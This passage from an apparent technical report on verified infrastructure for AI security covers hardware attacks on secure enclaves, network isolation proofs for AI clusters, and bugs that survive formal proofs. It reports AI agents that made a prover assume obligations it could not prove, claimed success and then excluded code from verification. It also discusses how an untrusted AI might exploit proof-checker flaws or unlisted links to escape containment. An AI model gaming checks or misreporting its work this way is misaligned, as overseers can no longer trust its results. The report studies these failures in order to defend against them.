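| Lin and colleagues | A5000 | 377,552 |
| Lin and colleagues | A4500 | 75,024 |
| Lin and colleagues | A4000 | 72,768 |

On an A6000 with error correction switched on, Lin and colleagues caused about one uncorrectable error an hour, and each one left the GPU unusable until somebody reset it. They also gained unauthorised control. Some triple bit flips escaped detection, and even after the error-correction circuit detected a double flip, the GPU ran for about ten milliseconds before the system stopped it, which was long enough for the attacker's program to use the corrupted data. A model in which detection stops the GPU immediately would have left out this attack.

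The lack of bit flips in tests of the A100 is weak evidence that data-centre GPUs are safe. A better attack method raised the number of flips on the A6000 about 7,000-fold, and nobody has published a comparable test of the newest accelerators' memory.

Designers could include Rowhammer in a formal model by allowing any bit near a row to flip once a program has opened that row more than *N* times between refreshes. Engineers would then prove that the memory controller never allows more than *N* openings in that interval. This is an ordinary safety property of a digital circuit, and the 2024 revision of the DDR5 memory standard defines counters that could support it. Choosing *N* is hard because the number of openings researchers needed to flip a bit fell from about 139,000 in 2014 to about 4,800 in some chips by 2020, and a failed attack does not prove that a limit is safe.

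### Physical access to the machine

Confidential computing is meant to protect a customer's data even from the owner of the server. The processor encrypts the customer's memory and signs an *attestation*, a statement of which software it is running. Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail* says the promised protection covers whole virtual machines and GPUs, even when attackers otherwise have full control.

In 2025 three attacks defeated the protections of secure enclaves by placing a small device between a memory module and the motherboard. Battering RAM and WireTap worked on machines with DDR4 memory, and TEE.fail extended the method to DDR5 systems from Intel and AMD. The equipment cost under $1,000. According to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), TEE.fail takes about three minutes and also requires control of the operating system's kernel.

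An attacker who can watch encrypted memory over time can learn secrets without breaking the encryption. The design assumed that nobody could do this. The encryption scheme is deterministic, so the same value at the same address always produces the same encrypted text (The Hacker News, 2025). If one location holds a single secret bit and the rest of its block never changes, only two encrypted texts can appear there. An attacker who learns which one means 1 can read the bit from then on.

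TEE.fail used such patterns to extract the keys that sign attestations. With these keys, an attacker could run AI workloads outside the protected environment and still pass Nvidia's check. A physical attack on one machine therefore endangers people who use others, because a stolen key can be used to sign a false attestation for an unprotected machine. The attack also weakens Ammann's reply that authentication can tie a proof to a particular system.

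The manufacturers don't dispute the results. Intel (2025) says physical attacks of this type are outside the scope of its protection, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no fix. Mixing a fresh value into the encryption at every write would hide the repetition, but it would need extra memory and bandwidth.

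Another answer is to enclose the hardware. *Part II* of a study of AI accelerators (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) distinguishes enclosures that leave evidence of tampering from enclosures that permanently disable the device when someone tampers with it. Evidence is enough if inspectors only need to know whether somebody has interfered. A device that must keep following a rule needs the second kind, because its owner might not care about being detected. An enclosure around the processor and its memory would make a TEE.fail device much harder to install. But the enclosure also has to let heat out and rarely raise false alarms, and confidence in it depends on physical tests.

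Petrie and Aarne also describe an attack on secure boot, which checks firmware for the manufacturer's signature before running it. Briefly disturbing the chip's voltage at the right moment can make the check accept firmware it should reject. Engineers can include such faults in a proof by assuming that the attacker can reverse the result of any one comparison. The proof would then fail for a single signature check but succeed for two separate checks in a row. It would not cover an attacker who could cause two faults.

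### Faulty and altered chips

Chips also fail without an attacker. In 2021 Google's engineers reported that a few cores in every several thousand machines gave wrong results without signalling an error. Meta described a core that computed the whole-number part of $1.1^{53}$ as 0 when the answer is 156. During 54 days of training its Llama 3 model on up to 16,384 GPUs, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions and traced six to silent data corruption. Other errors may have gone unnoticed. These failures violate the assumption that every chip made from a design computes the same function.

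Error-correcting memory doesn't help, because it faithfully stores the wrong result. Companies test their machines regularly and repeat important calculations on other cores. Some results are cheaper to check than to repeat. To check that the product of matrices *A* and *B* is *C*, a computer can choose a random list *r* of zeros and ones and test whether

$A(Br) = Cr$.

A wrong *C* passes each test with probability at most one half, so 20 independent tests reduce the chance to less than one in a million. For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, the 20 tests take less than 1% of the multiplications in the original calculation. On GPUs, the program has to accept small differences caused by rounding, so it might miss small errors.

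Deliberate changes are harder to find because whoever makes them can choose ones that tests won't trigger. The hidden capacitor described earlier adds a component, but in 2013 researchers described a subtler hardware trojan that changed only the chemical treatment of some transistors and left all the wiring in place. Later work showed that an electron microscope could reveal such changes.

A German team published a test of chip inspection in 2023. They photographed four chips, compared the images with altered design files, and found 37 of the 40 changes. All three misses were in the most advanced chip, which used a 28-nanometre process. The newest AI accelerators have much smaller features and tens of billions of transistors, so inspecting them would be harder.

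This kind of inspection destroys the chip, so buyers can inspect only a sample. If a factory altered 1% of a batch, a random sample of 300 chips would have about a 95% chance of including an altered one ($1 - 0.99^{300}$). If the factory altered only a few chips meant for one customer, a sample would probably miss them all.

### Whether models can keep up

The record differs sharply between leaks that are present in the RTL and effects that are not. A proof that secrets cannot affect timing covers every mechanism in the RTL, including new ones, so nobody has to predict the next attack that exploits a leak there. Lau and colleagues added branch predictors to their processor in less than a day, without changing the specification. Such proofs are hard to scale to larger designs. It took about eight years from the disclosure of Spectre to prove even a conservative defence on BOOM, and commercial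 processors are larger and keep changing. AI agents could shorten this delay, since they already write most of the proof in comparable work.

Researchers have always discovered physical effects outside the RTL, such as Rowhammer and Hertzbleed, before adding them to models. Updating a model can be quick, but chips already in use may stay vulnerable for years. Designers can do better by removing the opportunity for an attack, for example with a fixed clock or strict limits on memory access. These measures matter most against a capable AI that can run software on a machine but has no physical access to it. Against people with physical access, the evidence supports guards, enclosures and inspection more than proofs.

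A long public trial could show how complete the models are. A team would build a multicore processor with proofs covering correctness and leakage, connect it to memory with an enforced limit on row openings, and publish a list of everything the proofs leave out. Experts and AI systems would then spend several years attacking it through software. If every successful attack used something on the list, the models would be good enough to base plans on. If attackers kept exploiting unlisted effects, the critics would be right that a proof cannot secure a real machine, even against attackers without physical access.

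## Verifying networks

A server whose kernel and processor work exactly as proved can still send stolen data across a network that lets it out. Researchers have written proofs about four parts of a networked system:

- the rules by which switches and routers forward packets at a given moment (the data plane)
- the configurations and routing protocols that will produce those rules (the control plane)
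- security protocols such as TLS, which encrypts most web traffic and stops anyone between two machines from reading or altering their messages
- programs that run on several machines at once, such as a database that keeps copies in different buildings.

A proof about one of these gives no assurance about the others. TLS, for example, protects a stolen file leaving a data centre just as well as a legitimate one.

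### Computing with sets of packets

Suppose an AI cluster holds the addresses 10.1.0.0/16 and must not reach the internet. These addresses have 32 bits, and "/16" means that the first 16 are the same throughout the cluster. The other 16 can vary, so the cluster has $2^{16}$ = 65,536 addresses. The router at its edge applies the first rule that matches a packet:

| Rule | Source address | Destination | Action |
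|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.1.4.0/22 | Anywhere | Allow |
| 2 | 10.1.0.0/16 | Internet | Block |

An engineer added rule 1 so that some machines could download updates. To find out what the rule exposes, a tool can write each set of addresses as a pattern of bits, using x for a bit that may be 0 or 1. The first 16 bits are the same in both patterns, and the last 16 are as follows:

| Set | Third number | Fourth number |
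|---|---|---|
| Cluster | xxxxxxxx | xxxxxxxx |
| Rule 1 | 000001xx | xxxxxxxx |
| Both | 000001xx | xxxxxxxx |

The tool intersects the patterns bit by bit. An x matches anything, while a 0 opposite a 1 would mean that the sets have no address in common. Ten x's remain, so $2^{10}$ = 1,024 addresses, from 10.1.4.0 to 10.1.7.255, can reach the internet. The intersection finds all of them in a single step, whereas a test from one random address would have a 1 in 64 chance of finding the leak, and 100 such tests would miss it about 21% of the time.

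Kazemian, Varghese and McKeown (2012), in *Header Space Analysis*, extended this calculation to whole networks. They treat a packet's header as a string of bits with no fixed meaning, so the method works for any protocol. Each device becomes a function *T* that turns a set of incoming packets into a set of outgoing ones. It may drop some packets and rewrite others, for instance by replacing a private address with a public one. If *H* contains every packet that a machine could send, the packets that arrive after passing through devices 1 to *n* are

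$T_n(\ldots T_2(T_1(H)) \ldots)$.

The tool repeats this for every path. If nothing arrives by any path, no packet can get from the source to the destination. Addresses, port numbers and the protocol number together take up 104 bits, which allow about $2 \times 10^{31}$ different headers, too many to check one at a time.

The number of patterns can still grow quickly. Removing rule 1's addresses from the cluster leaves six patterns, one for each extra bit that the rule specifies. Kazemian and colleagues postponed such subtractions until the end, and their tests took more than 400 times as long when they didn't. On Stanford University's main network, they found 12 paths on which packets would circle for ever without a hop limit. The loops came from interactions between separate parts of the network, even though each part had its own mechanism for preventing loops.

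Checking existing rules finds a leak only after somebody has created it. *VeriFlow* (Khurshid, Zou and colleagues, 2013) instead checks each new rule before it reaches the switches. It groups packets into classes so that each device treats all packets in a class the same way. In the example, rule 1 affects only the 1,024 addresses it names, so the program can check them as one class and ignore the rest of the cluster. In tests with real routing data, about 99% of changes affected fewer than ten classes. A failed link can affect many more, and the program may then have to let new rules take effect before it has finished checking them.

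These methods work best when a device's treatment of a packet doesn't depend on earlier packets. Many firewalls keep a record of earlier packets, for example to let in a reply only if someone inside the network sent a request. Course slides from the University of Washington in 2021 called verification "a solved problem" for devices without such memory, but not for programmable devices or those with memory. *Comprehensive Verification of Packet Processing* (2024) reports machine-checked proofs that cover a packet's whole path through a programmable switch, including one about a firewall with memory. Its models of several of the switch's built-in components cover only some of their functions.

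### Predicting what configurations will do

Routers derive their forwarding rules from configurations, which engineers write in each manufacturer's own language, and from messages they exchange with other routers. *Lessons from the evolution of the Batfish configuration analysis tool* (Brown, Fogel and colleagues, 2023) describes Batfish, a program that reads the configurations, simulates the routing protocols and checks how the resulting rules handle sets of packets. Engineers can use it to find a leak before they install a change. One engineer thought that switching a network's connection to its internet provider required changes to two devices, but Batfish showed that it required changes to ten.

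Batfish's results depend on a model of how each router interprets its configuration. Brown and colleagues found that most errors in the model came from undocumented behaviour. For example, a configuration may refer to an undefined filter for incoming routes, and manufacturers don't document what the router will do in that case. The Batfish team compares the model every day with data from real router software, but acknowledges that this cannot guarantee that the model matches the routers' behaviour.

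Batfish also computes the rules for only one set of working links and one set of messages from outside networks at a time. Control-plane verification tries to cover many such situations at once. *CB-VER* (2026) describes a tool that divides this work into modules, and reports tests on artificial data-centre networks of up to 2,000 devices and on the configurations of Internet2, a real network with 10 internal routers and 283 outside neighbours. The data-centre tests included a check that the network blocks certain routes announced by a hostile neighbour. Such a check is closer to what AI security needs than one that assumes every neighbour is honest.

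### Tools in daily use

Network verification is more widely used day to day than most of the proofs described so far. *Scaling Data Plane Verification with Intent-based Slicing* (2024) lists several commercial products, and the largest cloud companies have built their own.

*Reachability Analysis for AWS-based Networks*, by Backes, Bayless and colleagues, describes Tiros, which translates a customer's virtual network on AWS into logic. Solvers then check, for example, whether anyone on the internet can log in to a particular machine. The investment firm Bridgewater used Tiros to prove, before deploying a network, that an attacker would have no path for taking data out. AWS still uses Tiros, as *Required API permissions for Reachability Analyzer* shows. When no path exists, the current service can list every setting a customer would have to change to open one, according to *Debugging network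 reachability with blocked paths*. A defender could use the list to see how many separate mistakes would expose a machine.

| Tool | What it checks | Largest published test considered here | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Header space analysis | Rules already in the network | Stanford's main network, with 757,000 forwarding entries | 13 seconds for a reachability test |
| VeriFlow | Each new rule | A simulated network with real routing data | Less than a millisecond per rule |
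| Batfish | Configurations | 2,735 devices with nearly 16 million routes | About 5 minutes, including 100 queries |
| Tiros | Virtual networks on AWS | Artificial networks of 100,000 virtual machines | Usually under an hour with the better solver; about 1.4 seconds for a typical customer |

Microsoft takes a different approach on its Azure cloud. *Validating datacenters at scale* (Padhye, Agrawal and colleagues, 2019) describes a tool that checks each switch against a *local contract*, which states where that switch should send packets for each destination. The contracts follow from the regular design of Azure's data centres. If every switch sends a packet one step nearer to its destination, the packet must arrive, by the same kind of induction used to verify loops in programs. The tool can check all the switches in parallel, without a snapshot of the whole network. Tantsura (2022) describes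 continuous checks of this type on more than 100,000 devices. However, *Switch as a Verifier* (2022) notes that Azure's contracts were designed only to ensure that all the shortest paths stay available. Proving isolation would need different contracts.

Smaller organisations have been slower to adopt these tools. Brown and colleagues blame a lack of automation, since a tool cannot check a change in advance if an engineer types it straight into a router. This should be less of an obstacle for AI clusters, because the companies that own the largest ones already automate their networks.

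The tools can also miss ways out that do not look like a forwarding path. Suppose machine A cannot reach the internet but can log in to B, which can. Tiros covers chains of logins with two rules:

- A can tunnel to B if A can log in to B.
- A can tunnel to C if A can tunnel to B and B can tunnel to C.

Any program that passes data on could act as B, including a mail server or the cluster's DNS server. A proof that no data can leave has to cover all of them. Dark Reading gives the example of a service with permission to read from a confidential store and write to a public one, a path that AWS's analysers would not detect. AWS's *How Reachability Analyzer works* lists further gaps, such as firewall rules based on domain names.

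### Verified protocols and a verified router

Even if a network's forwarding is proven correct, somebody who controls a router can read the packets that pass through it unless they are encrypted, and both the encryption protocol and its code must be correct. According to Thoughtworks, Microsoft developed verified components for the TLS encryption protocol in Project Everest. The project also verified an implementation of QUIC, a newer protocol for web traffic. The versions designed for verification ran much more slowly than OpenSSL, a widely used library, and the faster versions needed an extra proof that they behaved the same way. Speed may be less of a problem now that AI agents have verified Signal's main cryptographic protections in a compiled program.

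Even a perfect implementation of TLS doesn't hide the size and timing of messages, and it can't stop somebody from cutting the connection. It also doesn't make the machine at the other end trustworthy.

In *Protocols to Code*, Pereira, Limbeck and colleagues (2024) verified a router for SCION, a redesigned internet architecture that 14 major internet providers offer and that Swiss banks use to settle payments with one another. In SCION, the sender chooses a route and writes it into the packet. Each network along the way checks a cryptographic code to confirm that the networks on the route approved it. The researchers proved that packets travel only along approved routes, that packets never use the same link twice, and that no network has to carry traffic between two of its own providers, which would cost it money without earning any. These results hold for every network layout, even if attackers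 have stolen some networks' keys, except for unavoidable attacks on the compromised networks themselves.

The team proved these properties of a mathematical model in Isabelle. They then extracted a description of every message the router may send or receive, and used a solver-based tool to show that the router's code follows it. The code is 4,700 lines of Go that other people had written to run fast. The tool needed 13,400 lines of specifications and other annotations. That is fewer than three per line of code, because the solver filled in most of the reasoning, while the original seL4 proof needed more than 20 lines per line of code. The SCION work took about five person-years in total.

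The proofs exposed five attacks on the protocol, one of which let a sender invent any route, and 13 faults in the code that reviews and continual testing had missed. Pereira and colleagues also recommended an extra check to strengthen the protection against loops. With this check, attackers would have to compromise every network on a loop to make it possible, whereas previously one could be enough.

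A few of the router's functions had incomplete proofs at publication. The researchers assumed that Go's standard library, the compiler, the operating system and the hardware were correct, and that SCION approves the right routes. A router that dropped every packet would also satisfy the properties about routes. Most of the internet still uses the older Border Gateway Protocol, and verifying SCION's router does not protect that traffic.

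### The AWS outage of October 2025

Researchers have also verified programs that run across several machines, including some that let the machines agree on the order of events, although people later found bugs just outside what some of these proofs covered. A failure at AWS in October 2025 shows how much can depend on a program outside the part of a system that engineers have checked.

Just before midnight Pacific time on 19 October, machines in Northern Virginia lost the address of DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services need. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the failure to a *race*, an error that occurs only when programs act in an unlucky order. The programs in question maintained DynamoDB's entries in DNS, the system that turns names into internet addresses. A Planner regularly issued plans that listed where to send traffic, and three independent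 copies of an Enactor put them into effect. With invented plan numbers, the events were:

1. Enactor A picked up plan 2, confirmed that it was newer than the current plan 1, and then ran into unusually long delays.
2. The Planner issued many more plans, and Enactor B put plan 50 into effect.
3. Enactor B started to delete plans much older than its own.
4. Enactor A, still relying on its earlier check, replaced plan 50 with plan 2.
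5. Enactor B deleted plan 2, which removed all of DynamoDB's addresses.

The automation could not repair the empty entry, so people had to do it by hand. They restored DNS by 2:25 a.m., but other systems had fallen too far behind to recover. The system that manages AWS's physical servers had so much work waiting that tasks expired before it could finish them, and AWS had no established procedure for this. The whole event lasted more than 14 hours.

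According to Thoughtworks, AWS has used TLA+, a language for modelling distributed systems, to check how DynamoDB copies data and survives faults. The outage did not contradict those checks. Customers could still use copies of their data in other regions, though these lagged behind. AWS's account of the outage mentions no formal model of the DNS automation.

A model checker could have found this race with just two Enactors and three plans, but only if the model treated checking a plan and applying it as separate steps. An engineer who assumed that plans always take effect quickly might have combined the two steps, and so proved the safety of a system in which the race couldn't happen. One repair is to make the real system match that simpler model by having the Enactor compare the plans and write the new one in one indivisible step.

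AWS reported a loss of service but no leak. How such an outage would affect an AI cluster depends on how the cluster's controls fail. Under Tegmark and Omohundro's token scheme, chips that couldn't reach the issuer would stop when their hourly tokens expired, so an outage of more than two and a half hours would have shut them all down, which is safe but expensive. If operators instead had to send a command to stop the chips, the command might not have arrived.

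### What an AI cluster adds

Published tests of the tools described above mostly cover ordinary internet-style networks, but an AI cluster has several other connections that can carry data or commands.

| Connection | What it is for | What a proof about ordinary forwarding would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator fabric | Joins accelerators so that they can train or run one model together | A message can write directly to another machine's memory, so the proof must cover permissions for memory as well as routes |
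| Management controllers | Small computers inside servers that can restart them and replace their firmware | They often use a separate network and keep running when the server is off |
| Storage | Holds training data and model weights | Machines with no path between them can exchange data through a file that both can use |
| Operators' access | Lets staff repair and update the machines | A laptop may connect to the cluster and the internet at the same time |

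Kazemian and colleagues' method could be extended to an accelerator fabric because it does not depend on a particular protocol, but the manufacturer would have to document how its switches forward messages. Management controllers and storage need rules more like Tiros's login rules, applied to every service that can pass on data.

Isolation between customers inside a cluster is harder to prove than the absence of a route between them. If two customers share a link, one can signal to the other by sending so much traffic that the link slows down. A model of forwarding rules omits queues and delays, so it cannot reveal this channel.

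### Proving that there is no way out

Nobody can prove that an AI with access to the open internet will do no harm there. The internet consists of tens of thousands of independently run networks. Their routes change constantly, and no single person can see all their configurations. Even a complete map would not show the unknown bugs in other people's machines.

Proving that a cluster has no path to the internet is much easier. Let *K* be a set of devices that includes the whole cluster, and suppose that no device in *K* passes anything to a device outside it. A packet from the cluster starts in *K* and stays in *K* after each hop, so by induction it never leaves. The proof depends only on the devices with links that cross the boundary of *K*. Machines deeper inside can be faulty or hostile, and nobody has to model the internet.

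This argument depends on a complete list of the links. A forgotten cable, a management controller's second connection or a mobile phone plugged into a server would each make the proof irrelevant, and no analysis of configurations can find a link that is missing from the records. Inspectors would have to check the records against the physical connections in the building.

A cluster that serves customers can't be cut off completely, because its answers have to get out. Operators could instead require all its traffic to pass through a gateway. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) defines both requirements for a source *s*, a destination *t*, a gateway *w* and a class of traffic *c*:

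$\text{Isolate}(s,t,c) \equiv \neg\,\text{Reach}(s,t,c)$

$\text{Waypoint}(s,t,w,c) \equiv \text{Reach}(s,t,c) \land w \in \text{Path}(s,c)$

It proposes using such properties to check the work of AI agents that run networks. The verifier can reject a change that would open a route around the gateway without anyone having to understand why the agent proposed it. The agent must not be able to alter the verifier or the list of links. The gateway also needs its own proof, and it might not stop data hidden in permitted messages.

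The mathematics of forwarding is well established, but it is still unclear whether an operator can keep its model of the network complete while engineers change a working cluster every day. Inspectors could test this by secretly adding cables, opening storage permissions, connecting management controllers to the wrong network and changing routing rules. The operator would then try to find each fault with its verifier and usual inspections. If the operator's system missed 5% of such faults, it would have less than a 5% chance of catching 60 in a row ($0.95^{60} \approx 0.046$), so a perfect score on 60 varied faults would be good evidence that its miss rate is below 5%. If the operator found the bad routing rules but missed the cables and storage permissions, the proofs would be sound but would cover too little of the cluster to be relied on to contain a capable AI.

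## Errors that survive a proof

A checked proof establishes the theorem as written, which may not be the theorem people needed. Critics of provably safe infrastructure doubt that anyone can state the right theorem for a real system. People have used and attacked verified software long enough to provide some evidence. They have found serious errors, mostly in specifications, surrounding code and verification tools, and rarely in code that a completed proof covered.

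### Assumptions about the network and disk

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three verified research systems that keep copies of data on several machines. They read the code, ran it while duplicating packets and making disk operations fail, and checked whether a bug in one system also existed in the others. They found 16 bugs over more than eight months.

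Eleven of the 16 bugs concerned the unverified code that connects a verified program to the network and disk. Two were in specifications and three were in verification tools. The researchers also looked specifically for bugs in the protocols that the machines use to agree with one another, and found none.

Verdi's proof covered how the machines agree on the order of commands, but a bug in the unverified code let a client slip in an extra command. That code used spaces and newlines to separate commands, and it did not distinguish these separators from the same characters in a client's data. A client could therefore request an item whose name contained a newline and a second command. The server carried out both commands and sent two replies, although the client expected one. From then on, each reply answered the previous command, so a client that asked for `key1` received the value of `key2`.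 This was consistent with the proof, because the machines had still agreed on the order of the commands.

Nine of the 11 bugs crashed servers or made them hang, a serious failure for systems meant to keep working when a machine fails. But the code that connects verified and unverified parts usually has only a few hundred lines, so engineers can test it thoroughly. Fonseca and colleagues built tools that detected 13 of the 16 bugs. Engineers can also verify more of the connecting code. IronFleet had the least unverified code of the three systems, and none of the 11 bugs was in IronFleet.

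Testing assumptions works for hardware models too, as the xv6 researchers found when they compared theirs with a real board.

### Unverified code around a verified core

CompCert, the verified C compiler, shows the limits of a proof's protection more clearly. For *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues wrote Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the results. If the results differed, at least one compiler had made a mistake. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested sometimes crashed and sometimes silently produced wrong code.

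According to Fonseca and colleagues, 11 of those bugs were in CompCert. They were outside the verified optimisation stages, mostly in the then-unverified part that reads the C program. In another case, CompCert produced a PowerPC instruction with an offset of −44,432, which does not fit in the instruction's 16-bit field. CompCert's model of the processor omitted this limit. The next tool in the chain rejected the instruction, so the mistake did not lead to a faulty program.

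*a clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019) quotes the result of the six years of random testing mentioned earlier. By early 2011, CompCert's development version was the only compiler in which Csmith could find no wrong-code errors. This is strong evidence that the proof worked, because the same tool kept finding errors in the other compilers.

Cryptographic libraries show a similar pattern. *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026) reviews nine years of experience with the HACL\* library, whose code runs in Firefox and Linux. Bhargavan's team twice found mistakes in the specifications, but most of the reported bugs were in the unverified C code that adapts the library to different machines. That code has about 1,800 lines, compared with about 135,000 generated from verified sources.

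A proof also depends on the software that runs the verified program. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an April 2026 test of lean-zip, a compression library that ten AI agents had written and verified. Another agent, which had no information about the proofs, tested the library 105 million times. It found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found two flaws outside that code, either of which a malicious file of 156 bytes could trigger.

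The more serious flaw was in the Lean runtime, the software beneath every compiled Lean program. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserved *n* + 24 bytes of memory. If a file's stated size was $2^{64}-1$ bytes, the 64-bit sum wrapped round to 23, so the runtime reserved only 23 bytes and the program could write far past the end of them. This is the same mistake as in the buffer program. Lean version 4.29.1 corrected it (Lean, 2026). The other flaw was in lean-zip's archive reader, which no theorems covered. When a file's stated size was several exabytes, the reader tried to reserve that much memory without checking the figure, and crashed.

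### Properties nobody stated

Sometimes the code, the proof and the specification are all correct, but the specification omits something essential. The best-known example is in Wi-Fi. When a laptop joins a protected network, it exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on an encryption key. Researchers had proved that the key stays secret and that each side can confirm the other's identity. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed that an attacker could still read encrypted traffic.

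The laptop starts using the key after it receives the third message and sends the fourth. If the access point doesn't receive the fourth message, it sends the third again. When many devices received the third message again, they reinstalled the same key and reset their packet counter. An attacker could force this by blocking the fourth message.

The reset is dangerous because the device combines the key with the counter to produce a *keystream*, a string of bits that hides the message. If the counter repeats, so does the keystream *k*. Let $m_1$ and $m_2$ be two messages encrypted with it, and let ⊕ compare two strings bit by bit and give 1 wherever they differ. The attacker sees $c_1 = m_1 \oplus k$ and $c_2 = m_2 \oplus k$, and can compute

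$c_1 \oplus c_2 = m_1 \oplus m_2$.

An attacker who can guess the first message then learns the second without learning the key. The original theorem is still true, but it did not require a device to install each key only once. In 2020, other researchers proved the repaired protocol secure using a model that included the packet counters. Formal methods could therefore express the missing property, but people stated it only after seeing the attack.

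AI agents can leave out much simpler properties. Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, had agents write security software in the SPARK language. One agent wrote code for SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote machines. SSH derives each encryption key by hashing the values

$K,\ H,\ X,\ \text{session ID}$

in that order, where *K* is a shared secret, *H* summarises the opening exchange and *X* is a letter that identifies the key. The agent put *X* before *H*. The code still passed every proof obligation, and the opening exchange succeeded because it did not depend on the derived keys. The mistake came to light only when OpenSSH, a widely used implementation, could not decrypt the first encrypted packet.

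For this module, the tools had proved only that the code would not fail with a run-time error such as an overflow. The proof did not cover the order of the fields. Tests against an independent implementation were essential because two copies of the agent's program would have derived the same wrong keys and communicated with each other normally.

Engineers can look for properties missing from a specification by breaking the program to see whether its proof fails. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of IronFleet to disable the feature that stops the server from carrying out the same request twice, and the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that their definition of correctness did not include this feature, but a bank that used the server to transfer money would need it. The Signal team ran the same kind of test when it reintroduced bugs. Swapping two fields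 in Philipp's SSH code would have left every proof intact, revealing that no theorem depended on their order.

### Wrong and empty theorems

A specification may cover the right property but describe it incorrectly. In *Verification Theatre*, Kobeissi (2026) reports 13 vulnerabilities in two cryptographic libraries maintained by Cryspen. Four were in specifications and proofs. The other nine were in unverified code, including one that caused decryption failures in Signal.

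One of the four concerned ML-KEM, a method of agreeing on keys that is meant to resist quantum computers. ML-KEM stores numbers in compressed form and later expands them. To expand a *d*-bit number *y*, it multiplies *y* by 3,329, divides by $2^d$ and rounds to the nearest whole number. Programmers can round a division by adding half the divisor first, so the correct formula is

$\left\lfloor \dfrac{3329\,y + 2^{d-1}}{2^d} \right\rfloor$,

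where the brackets mean "round down". The specification added 1,664 instead of $2^{d-1}$. That is correct for compression, where the divisor is 3,329, but not for expansion. With *d* = 1 and *y* = 0, the specification gives 832 instead of 0.

The running program used the right formula, but its specification contained the wrong definition. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) explains that Cryspen's build system skipped the proof that would have compared the two. Because they disagreed, no valid proof could have shown that they matched, and anyone who tried to finish the proof would have discovered the mistake. Symbolic Software is therefore wrong to argue that even a complete proof would only have shown that the program matched the wrong definition.

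The two companies are in an open dispute, and Kobeissi's company has since released a competitor to one of the libraries. Bhargavan wrote in February 2026 that nobody had found a bug in the verified code. The ML-KEM example is consistent with this, because the running code was correct. But Cryspen's documentation listed modules as verified when the default build did not check their proofs, so customers could not tell how much protection they had.

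The Ethereum Foundation found a wider range of errors in SP1 Hypercube, a system that produces a short cryptographic certificate showing that a RISC-V program ran correctly. Others can check the certificate instead of rerunning the program. Its developers announced in October 2025 that they and another company had verified 62 instructions in Lean. In *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, Gunton (2026) counts complete, correct proofs for 51.

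| Instructions | Claimed | Complete and correct | Problems with the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic and logic | 41 | 40 | One theorem had contradictory assumptions |
| Jumps and branches | 10 | 7 | One theorem excluded valid inputs; two instructions had no theorem |
| Memory | 11 | 4 | Six proofs were unfinished, four of them with wrong specifications; one instruction had no theorem |

The theorem about SP1's version of the RISC-V jump instruction, discussed earlier, missed a real bug because it excluded valid inputs. The instruction should add the offset to the register's value and clear the lowest bit of the sum, so if the register holds 8 and the offset is 1, the program should continue at address 8. SP1 did not clear the bit, so it got 9 and rejected the result because it was not a multiple of four. The theorem assumed that the sum was already a multiple of four, so it did not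 cover this case. RISC-V's standard tests exposed the bug. An attacker might have used it to stop the system from producing certificates, but could not have used it to obtain a certificate for a false result.

The theorem with contradictory assumptions required the same value to be both 0 and 1. No run can satisfy both conditions, so the theorem was *vacuous*, meaning it would have been true of any circuit, including a broken one. A theorem about the buffer program that assumed both `len` ≤ 64 and `len` ≥ 100 would also hold for the faulty version. Lean accepts such a theorem because it is logically true. Engineers can guard against this by requiring at least one example that satisfies all of a theorem's assumptions. After somebody corrected the SP1 theorem, the circuit turned out to be correct.

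The specifications for instructions that load two or four bytes from memory wrongly described loading one byte. The mistake was not visible in the theorems' names, so a reviewer had to compare each theorem's statement with the RISC-V description to find it.

### Unchecked proofs and faulty checkers

People can be wrong about whether anyone has checked a proof. Cryspen's skipped modules included a false lemma that certain 12-bit numbers always fit in a single bit. An ordinary run of the checker would have rejected it. A project can prevent this by checking every proof whenever its code changes and generating its public list of verified modules from the results.

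AI agents sometimes skip checks on purpose. When one of Philipp's agents could not prove several obligations, it inserted commands that made the prover assume them, and then reported success. After Philipp prohibited this, agents began excluding whole sections of code from verification. He could not ban all exclusions, because some code, such as network communication code, legitimately needs them. An automatically generated list of assumptions and exclusions, like the xv6 project's list of axioms, would expose such gaps, but a person would still have to decide which ones are acceptable.

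Software around the prover can also make a failure look like a success. IronFleet's build tool read only the prover's first message, which reported no errors, and missed the next, which reported that the prover had crashed. As a result, it accepted every program, even one that asserted a plain falsehood. Fonseca and colleagues recommend regularly giving the tools something false to check that they reject it.

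Lean's users can run long calculations as compiled code instead of having its kernel check them. Freer (2026), in the MIT lecture *Lean: A Different Take on Verification*, explains that this can be 10,000 times faster but requires people to trust the compiler as well. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) demonstrates the risk. For an operation that extracts one byte at an enormous position in a piece of text, Lean's mathematical definition returned nothing, but the compiled code returned the whole text. Trail of Bits used both answers to prove that an empty text equals a non-empty one. Lean then accepted a very short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem based on that contradiction.

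This was not a flaw in Lean's kernel, and Lean's list of the proof's axioms showed that the proof relied on compiled code. A reader who examined that list, rather than checking only that Lean accepted the proof, would have been suspicious. Kernel flaws are harder to detect because the list does not reveal them. Independent checkers reduce the risk but do not remove it, as the bug shared by Lean's kernel and nanoda showed.

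A proof checker that is reliable enough for honest mathematicians may not be reliable enough for Tegmark and Omohundro's plan, because an untrusted AI could deliberately search for a flaw in it. One flaw would let the AI run any program. The machines that enforce proof-carrying code therefore need small checkers that experts have spent years trying to break, and they should probably refuse proofs that depend on calculations done by compiled code.

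### Comparison with unverified software

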